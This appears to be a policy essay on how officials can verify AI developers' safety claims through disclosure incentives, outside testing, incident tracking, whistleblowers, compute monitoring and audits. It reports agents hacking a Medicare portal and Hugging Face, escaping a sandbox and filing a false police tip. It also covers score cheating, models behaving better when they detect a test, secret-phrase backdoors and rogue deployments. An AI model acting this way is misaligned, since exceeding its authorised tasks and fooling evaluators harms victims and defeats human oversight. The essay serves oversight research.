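- **Tying hands:** a public commitment that is embarrassing or expensive to break.
- **Sunk costs:** money spent at the start, for instance on test facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** payments that continue, such as those for sustained verification.
- **Reducible costs:** money spent up front that the company may later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

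Most safety assurances belong to the first group, and they are credible only to the extent that breaking them carries a penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how states can reassure rivals, says the penalty for breaking a public commitment is probably too small to make the commitment credible by itself. AI companies have sometimes faced almost no penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of their voluntary commitments as "failing". Its example is OpenAI, which in mid-2024 dissolved its superalignment team, a group working on how to control AI much more capable than people, without triggering any accountability mechanism.

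### Silence when proof is possible

If a company can prove a claim but doesn't, its silence is evidence against the claim. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. As Hotz and Xiao explain, it suggests that companies that know the quality of their products have strong incentives to disclose it voluntarily.

Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, and each knows its own score and can prove it for free. If they all keep quiet, an official will assume each has the average score of 5.5. The developer with a 10 does better by proving its score. The official then assumes an average of 5 for the remaining nine, so the developer with a 9 proves its score too. This continues until only the developer with a 1 has no reason to prove its score, so the official can treat silence as an admission of the lowest score.

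The argument fails if disclosure hurts the developer. Suppose proving a score sets a developer back by the equivalent of two points. The process then stops at the developer with a 5. It would end up with 3 if it proved its score, and it gets the same 3 by staying silent with the four below it. Half the developers stay silent, and the official cannot tell the mediocre ones among them from the worst. In AI safety, disclosure often has real drawbacks for the developer, as when it would reveal details of how a company guards its model weights.

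It also breaks down if some developers don't know their own score. A company that never ran a test has no result to publish, and a company that disliked its result can pretend it never ran the test. An official can make that harder by asking whether the developer ran the test and requesting a record of every run. Neither request helps when nobody can yet prove the claim in question, such as that a model has no hidden aims.

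Finally, the official has to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold a piece of information and the other had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An official who approves a few models a year, and may never learn which were dangerous, gets hardly any feedback. Dranove and Jin's review of the evidence from real markets also concludes that unravelling, in which suspicion of silence leads everyone to disclose, often does not happen.

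### What the record suggests

If an assurance barely changes the odds, the official's starting belief matters a great deal. The table repeats the example above with different starting beliefs.

| Belief before | After the assurance | After the assurance and a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 70% | 72% | 92% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |

A government deciding how far to trust a developer's word can start with how companies have acted on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them made in 2023. It uses 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded closely to the commitments, and evidence from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 per cent, and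 Apple, which signed a year later than the first companies, 13 per cent.

These scores measure how much compliance each company had shown publicly. Missing evidence counted as zero, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some points were too easy to earn. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no audio or images got full marks automatically. The commitments were also vague enough that two scorers working separately disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements.

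Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights. The study gives the average as both 17 and 23 per cent, because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. Both figures are low, but this is also the area where companies have the best reason to keep quiet. It is more worrying for governments that only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with them.

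The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly reports that companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on watermarking and worst on securing model weights. It bases this on a single study whose findings match those of Wang and colleagues, so an official should not count it as separate evidence.

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they would handle severe risks. This required little more than writing a document and putting it online, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese ones.

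The safety frameworks that the twelve companies published lacked substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33 per cent and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are only partly due to a demanding standard.

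Stelling and colleagues judged what companies wrote, and a company's practices may be better or worse than what it wrote. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, after committing in its framework to share such results. The scorers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

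A company can score low here without breaking its word, because many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and a promise worded that way is hard to break. An official who hears that a developer has always complied with its own framework should therefore read the framework before giving the developer any credit.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do, and that four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

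The institute that produces the index campaigns on AI risk, and two of the indicators give companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute also admits that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so its grades also rest partly on the developers' word.

These studies suggest that an official's initial confidence in an assurance should depend on the type of claim, though none gives the probability that a particular assurance is true. The leading companies have a fairly good record of keeping promises when everyone can see whether they have kept them. For instance, all 16 companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Their record on work that outsiders cannot see is poor or missing, so an official has little basis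 for starting with as much as 70 per cent confidence in assurances about it.

### Acts that cost the developer something

Developers sometimes appear to give up money for safety. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

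A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI acted in its own commercial interest. An agent that acts without permission and misreports its work is a bad product, and customers would have complained. The company was also under pressure, since another incident could have been very expensive. Its models had already attacked Hugging Face and got into an Australian health database. On 20 September another of its agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, and OpenAI suspended some work with its most powerful models.

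Whatever the real motive was, the official only needs to ask how likely an unsound developer would have been to do the same. Suppose a sound developer would have shelved such a model with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and a 70 per cent belief that the developer is sound rises to 95 per cent. If bad publicity and a faulty product raise the unsound developer's probability to 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the belief rises only to 82 per cent, which is still a much larger increase than the two points from a bare assurance. The decision also showed that OpenAI's tests could catch these faults and that somebody was able to act on the results.

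Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a list of decisions that put the company at a disadvantage, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on the blog thezvi. Amodei writes that Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence. Amodei thinks the delay lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

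Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on the list were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. A wave of hacking with Mythos, then its newest model, would have been a disaster for the company, and the government might not have allowed an earlier release anyway. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. Officials also can't learn from a delay in public release how the company was using the model internally.

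Amodei's list also includes strict filters on biological questions. They block some legitimate research, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The selfish explanation is less damaging here because a biological attack planned with Claude would ruin Anthropic, which gives the company a lasting reason to keep the filters. That is some reassurance to an official who only wants to know whether they will stay in place.

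An expensive act is evidence only for related claims. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, which shows it was willing to lose business over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That decision is little evidence of whether the company's tests would find a hidden aim in the model.

Amodei wrote the list in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, whose own list included $500 billion in computing deals and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Both chose examples that suited their arguments. An official also needs the ordinary cases, especially the releases that went ahead on schedule despite worrying test results. Only the developer has that record, so the official should ask for every release decision of the past year and the test results the decision-makers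 had seen.

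## Gathering evidence without entering the company

A government with no right to enter a company can still test the company's products, hear from the people the company affects, and track what it buys and builds. Developers have less control over this evidence than over their own reports. In the best-known success of this approach, outside checks exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015, after official tests had missed it for years.

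### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that it meets emission limits. Manufacturers were responsible for testing their own cars after production, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked only a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). Volkswagen's diesels passed because their software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a test, and only then. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers according to a fixed schedule. The software detected that schedule from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

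The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, exposed this without setting out to find fraud. It had found high emissions from diesel cars in Europe, suspected that European tests were too weak, and commissioned West Virginia University to measure cars sold under the stricter American rules. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes how the university's researchers fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with measuring equipment about the size of a couple of shoe boxes and drove them through Californian cities and up to Seattle. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW averaged at or below the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could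 comply in real traffic.

The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. The university published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and the board demanded an explanation. The case covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before sale, had also missed the cheating.

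The researchers succeeded because they could obtain the product without the maker's help, measure it in ordinary use, and compare the result with a legal limit. An official checking an AI model can usually do the first, but the other two are harder.

### Testing a released model

Anyone with an account can give tasks to a released model, and a government can open an account in another name. Such tests show what the model can do, how easily users get round its refusals, and how it compares with its rivals. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes such comparisons. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to cheat for a higher score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9 per cent of the time. Nvidia helped introduce 12 of the 17 tests, but one result suggests it did not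 shape them in its own favour, because one of its models did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its prompts, with attacks succeeding 94.3 per cent of the time.

Tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean runs support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 tasks, but a model that customers use for millions of tasks a day could still fail thousands of times a day. Some dangerous events are much rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched its records for cases in which a model under test had reached the open internet, and found roughly one for every 120 million transcripts. No outsider could afford to run enough tests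 to find such cases.

A developer can also make the results misleading by training a model on well-known test questions, giving recognised testers a more cautious version or changing the model a week after the test. In April 2025 Meta entered a popular public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. A government can make this harder by keeping its questions secret, buying access as an ordinary customer and repeating the test on unannounced dates. It has time to do so once a model is on sale, whereas outsiders invited to test a model before release often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

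Tests of released models do not cover what the company runs internally. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 lacked the public models' usual safeguards, so even thorough testing of those models would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but AI models can learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. This evaluation awareness is now common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*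 (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. However, it gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. There is some evidence that the change can make a model look safer than it is. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

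This weakens the inference from good behaviour in a test. In the earlier example, sound developers pass 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent, so a pass by itself raises an official's belief that the developer is sound from 70 to 91 per cent. Suppose that an unsound developer's model passes 80 per cent of the time, rather than 20, when awareness affects its behaviour. If awareness affects its behaviour in 43 per cent of runs, a pass raises the official's belief only to 82 per cent. If it does so in 96 per cent of runs, the belief rises only to 73 per cent.

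Bad behaviour in a test should still count as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after finding that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated.

The closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road test would be to compare a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real work. OpenAI did this in November with six of its models, using anonymised records from Codex, its programming tool. The models' output expressed suspicion of a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs but in only 5 to 24 per cent of real cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models also followed warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in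 the test than in real work, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so the scores remain useful for comparing models.

Outsiders can't repeat that study because they don't have OpenAI's records. But a government that uses the model in its own departments can compare its own records with its test results without asking the developer for anything.

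### Who knew what, and when

Victims, customers and cloud providers can report incidents that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. An incident report can prove that something happened, but not how often it happens or what caused it. Incidents in Australia and Philadelphia in 2026 showed how much such reporting depends on someone noticing the problem.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one public body, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

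Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency did not notice the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

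OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

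In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip through a police website, writing that it might have information about an unsolved murder and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Officers then found it in the website's records, marked as spam (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

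| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police website |
|---|---|---|
| Model acted | 18 June (US date) | 18 July |
| Developer found out | 11 August | 28 September |
| Developer told the victim | 10 September | 7 October |
| Public found out | 24 September | 9 October |
| Days from act to discovery | 54 | 72 |
| Days from discovery to notification | 30 | 9 |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was nearly twelve weeks, and for most of that time Anthropic did not know about the tip either. Laws that make developers report incidents within hours or days of discovering them could therefore have shortened only the smaller part of each delay. To shorten the rest, developers would have to search their records sooner, or victims would have to recognise when they are dealing with an AI agent. Governments can help victims do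 this by asking developers which internet addresses their agents use and searching public agencies' logs for those addresses.

Developers also influence how serious an incident looks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and called the impact minimal. The public can check that description in the Philadelphia case because the police identified themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day Anthropic published, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

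Customers and cloud providers can supply evidence without waiting for a developer to search its records. A customer can keep its own log of failures, although its contract may stop it from publishing them. A cloud provider may notice traffic leaving a test environment that should have none. But it has reasons to keep quiet about a large client, and some providers have also invested in the developer. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. A government that wants reports from customers and cloud providers should offer them a confidential channel and make sure someone reads the reports promptly, which did not happen in Canberra.

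### What staff can disclose

Employees can reveal things that outside tests and logs would not show, such as a warning that managers overruled. They can also contradict the company's optimism. According to NPR, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Employees usually have a financial interest in the company, so they have little to gain from inventing a statement like that. But one person sees only part of a large company and may have a grievance, so an official should ask for dates, documents and the names of others who were present.

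The law protects some of these people. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, bans retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees may have to rely on more general laws. The protected recipients do not include foreign governments, so an employee in San Francisco who reported the Medicare breach to the Australian government would be taking a greater risk than one who reported it to the state attorney general. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

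Whistleblower protection also affects how much an official can infer from silence. Suppose 20 employees would know about a serious cover-up, and each would independently have a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98^20, or 67 per cent, so silence is weak evidence that there is no cover-up. If better protection raises each person's chance of reporting to 10 per cent, the chance of silence falls to 12 per cent. An official who was initially 70 per cent confident that the company was hiding nothing would, after hearing no reports, be 78 per cent confident in the first case and 95 per cent confident in the second.

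A lack of complaints from staff can be misleading if the developer limits who knows about a problem or penalises them financially for talking. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An official can ask to see a developer's standard employment and exit agreements before treating a lack of complaints as reassuring.

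### Chips, power and buildings

Training a frontier model requires a vast number of chips, which a company has to buy or rent, put in a building and supply with electricity. Outsiders can use these to estimate how much computation a developer could carry out:

operations = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, they complete about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold at which SB 53 starts to apply. With their servers and cooling, they would use roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A project that big leaves traces in chip sales, planning applications, requests for grid connections and satellite images.

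These traces can expose a false statement. In spring 2025, Memphis's mayor said that xAI was running only 15 of the gas turbines at its data centre there. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then published aerial thermal images that it said showed 33 turbines giving off heat.

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look much alike from outside. If an official knows only that a developer uses 10 to 90 per cent of its chips for training and runs them at 20 to 50 per cent of their top speed, the highest estimate of training computation is more than 20 times the lowest. Hardware that produced verifiable records of what it had run would narrow that range. Developers can widen it by spreading a training run over several sites, renting chips through intermediaries or training in a data centre that also serves customers. Physical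 evidence is therefore most useful for checking whether a developer could have built a much larger model than it declared, but it cannot show whether the resulting model is safe.

### Filings and job records

Company filings are less technical, but false statements in them can lead to prosecution or investor lawsuits. Publicly traded companies must disclose major spending, legal disputes and significant risks, and their filings describe the board's committees. A private developer publishes much less, though its lenders, suppliers and foreign subsidiaries may have to file documents that mention it.

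Officials can use job advertisements and employees' online profiles to check a company's promises about staff. These sources could show, for example, whether the company is hiring for the monitoring team it promised under the White House accord, who leads the team and whether its members already had similar jobs. They can't show whether anyone listens to the team. A company can also advertise posts it never fills or give existing employees new titles, so departures may be more informative than advertisements. If half of a safety team leaves within a few months, an official has good reason to ask why and to contact the people who left.

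### When the developer is abroad

Foreign developers' models are easiest to test when the developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, and the developer cannot see the questions or swap in a more cautious version. The UK's AI Security Institute included open-source models among the more than 30 it tested in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In Gray Swan's comparisons, attacks using hidden malicious instructions succeeded 64.7 per cent of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A government could run a similar test without asking Moonshot or Beijing.

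Officials who have the weights can also run tests that an ordinary account doesn't allow. They can retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what a criminal could do with it. If a little retraining is enough to remove them, the developer's assurances about those safeguards should count for very little, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

Even full access to a model's weights doesn't let officials check everything. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, which would be hard to find by testing because even eight letters and digits have about 2.8 trillion possible combinations. Officials also can't tell from the weights what happened during training, how the company protects its systems, or whether it keeps a stronger model for its own use. The developer may also run a different version on its own website, so officials should test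 that version too if their citizens use it.

Satellite images and chip sales can still show roughly how much a foreign developer is building. Employees are harder to reach, especially if their government might treat disclosure as a crime. For claims about training and company practice, officials may have little besides the developer's statements and whatever its home government is willing to share.

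## Choosing, paying and instructing an auditor who is allowed inside

Officials cannot learn from product tests or satellite images how a developer trained a model, what its agents do inside the company, or whose objections managers overruled before a release, so somebody has to go inside and look. The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. An official can learn very little from an auditor's name but much more from the contract, which settles what the auditor examines, how much they can see, who picked and pays them, what they may publish and whether anybody checks their work.

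### What the auditor examines

An audit can be accurate about one part of a company and still mislead readers who take the finding to apply to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved model and missing the rest. A frontier developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 could have been correct in every detail and still missed the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face in July.

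Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The developer might give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some requests to a different model. An audit from last month then no longer describes the product people are using.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model that refuses to write a cyberattack in one conversation may supply harmless-looking pieces of it in twenty others, which a program can then assemble. Assessing the parts separately can also overstate the risk, because a model that looks dangerous on its own may pose little risk under strong controls.

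The last kind, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public product well but leave its training computers or stored model weights exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor assessed. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. METR came fairly close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or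 permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. That conclusion depends on the companies' controls as well as the agents' abilities, so no test of a single model could have supported it.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside organisations are narrower. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. This work could be valuable, but none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

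An official should also ask what the developer wants the outsider for. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes its member companies' practices and lists three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. Goodfire's work mostly serves the third purpose. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives a government little reason to believe a particular claim.

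### How much the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment starting soon.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
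| 2. Moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
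| 3. High | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; authority to examine anything; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; serious misstatements | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
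| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computers; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-tested cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The biggest change comes between the second and third levels. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second, they gather their own evidence but assume that the company isn't deceiving them and that the areas they sampled resemble the rest. Only these two levels were feasible in 2026, and neither can settle an official's suspicion that a developer is hiding a training run.

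Cost should not stop a large developer from paying for a second-level audit, since $1 million is only 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The shortage of skilled auditors is a much bigger constraint. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would get more work if governments adopted their proposals, but they are also the people who know how far current audits fall short.

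The next table lists the terms of the main engagements of 2026. The terms come from METR, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, thezvi, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

| Engagement | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
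|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March | One-month assessment window | Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it | Companies could redact non-public information but not veto the report |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | Three researchers, six days on site | Seven set questions about one week of activity; no use of the main model involved | OpenAI could redact |
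| METR at Anthropic, on the speed of AI research | 12 August to 29 October; about 15 interviews | Interviews excluded the most sensitive topics; Anthropic withheld some data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people, ongoing | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; redactions only in narrow, predefined categories |
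| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Selected models and data; OpenAI approves which staff it may interview | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks | Selected models, tests and documents | No public results about models that are only for internal use |

METR's embedded team has the best terms. According to Infobae, its members have company computers and office space, and Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. This access goes beyond the second assurance level in some respects but falls short of the third, at which no part of the company is off limits.

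Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November agreements do not provide it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees message each other. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

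The restriction on interviews is serious. Suppose an engineer on the list tells Apollo that managers skipped a test before a release. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects the company from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm its own mistake. An engineer who is not on the list would probably not come forward, because OpenAI would hear about it first. A government that helps to write the contract should insist on private interviews with people the auditor chooses.

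Access is also of little use without enough people to examine the material. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack originally had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Most of that analysis ran on an OpenAI model that had itself played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent's summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the agent did this on purpose. Even so, an auditor who needs AI to read the records should use at least one model from another company.

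Anthropic compares its embedded team with the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavourable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right if the aim is to vouch for the whole company, but six people could check a few of its most important claims thoroughly. The official should choose those claims and treat everything the team did not check as unaudited.

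### Who chooses the auditor

In every engagement in the table, the developer chose the auditor or agreed to let it in. In many cases, OpenAI also has the right to approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Auditors differ in how strict they are, so a developer that can choose its auditor can hire a lenient one without bribing anyone. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted.

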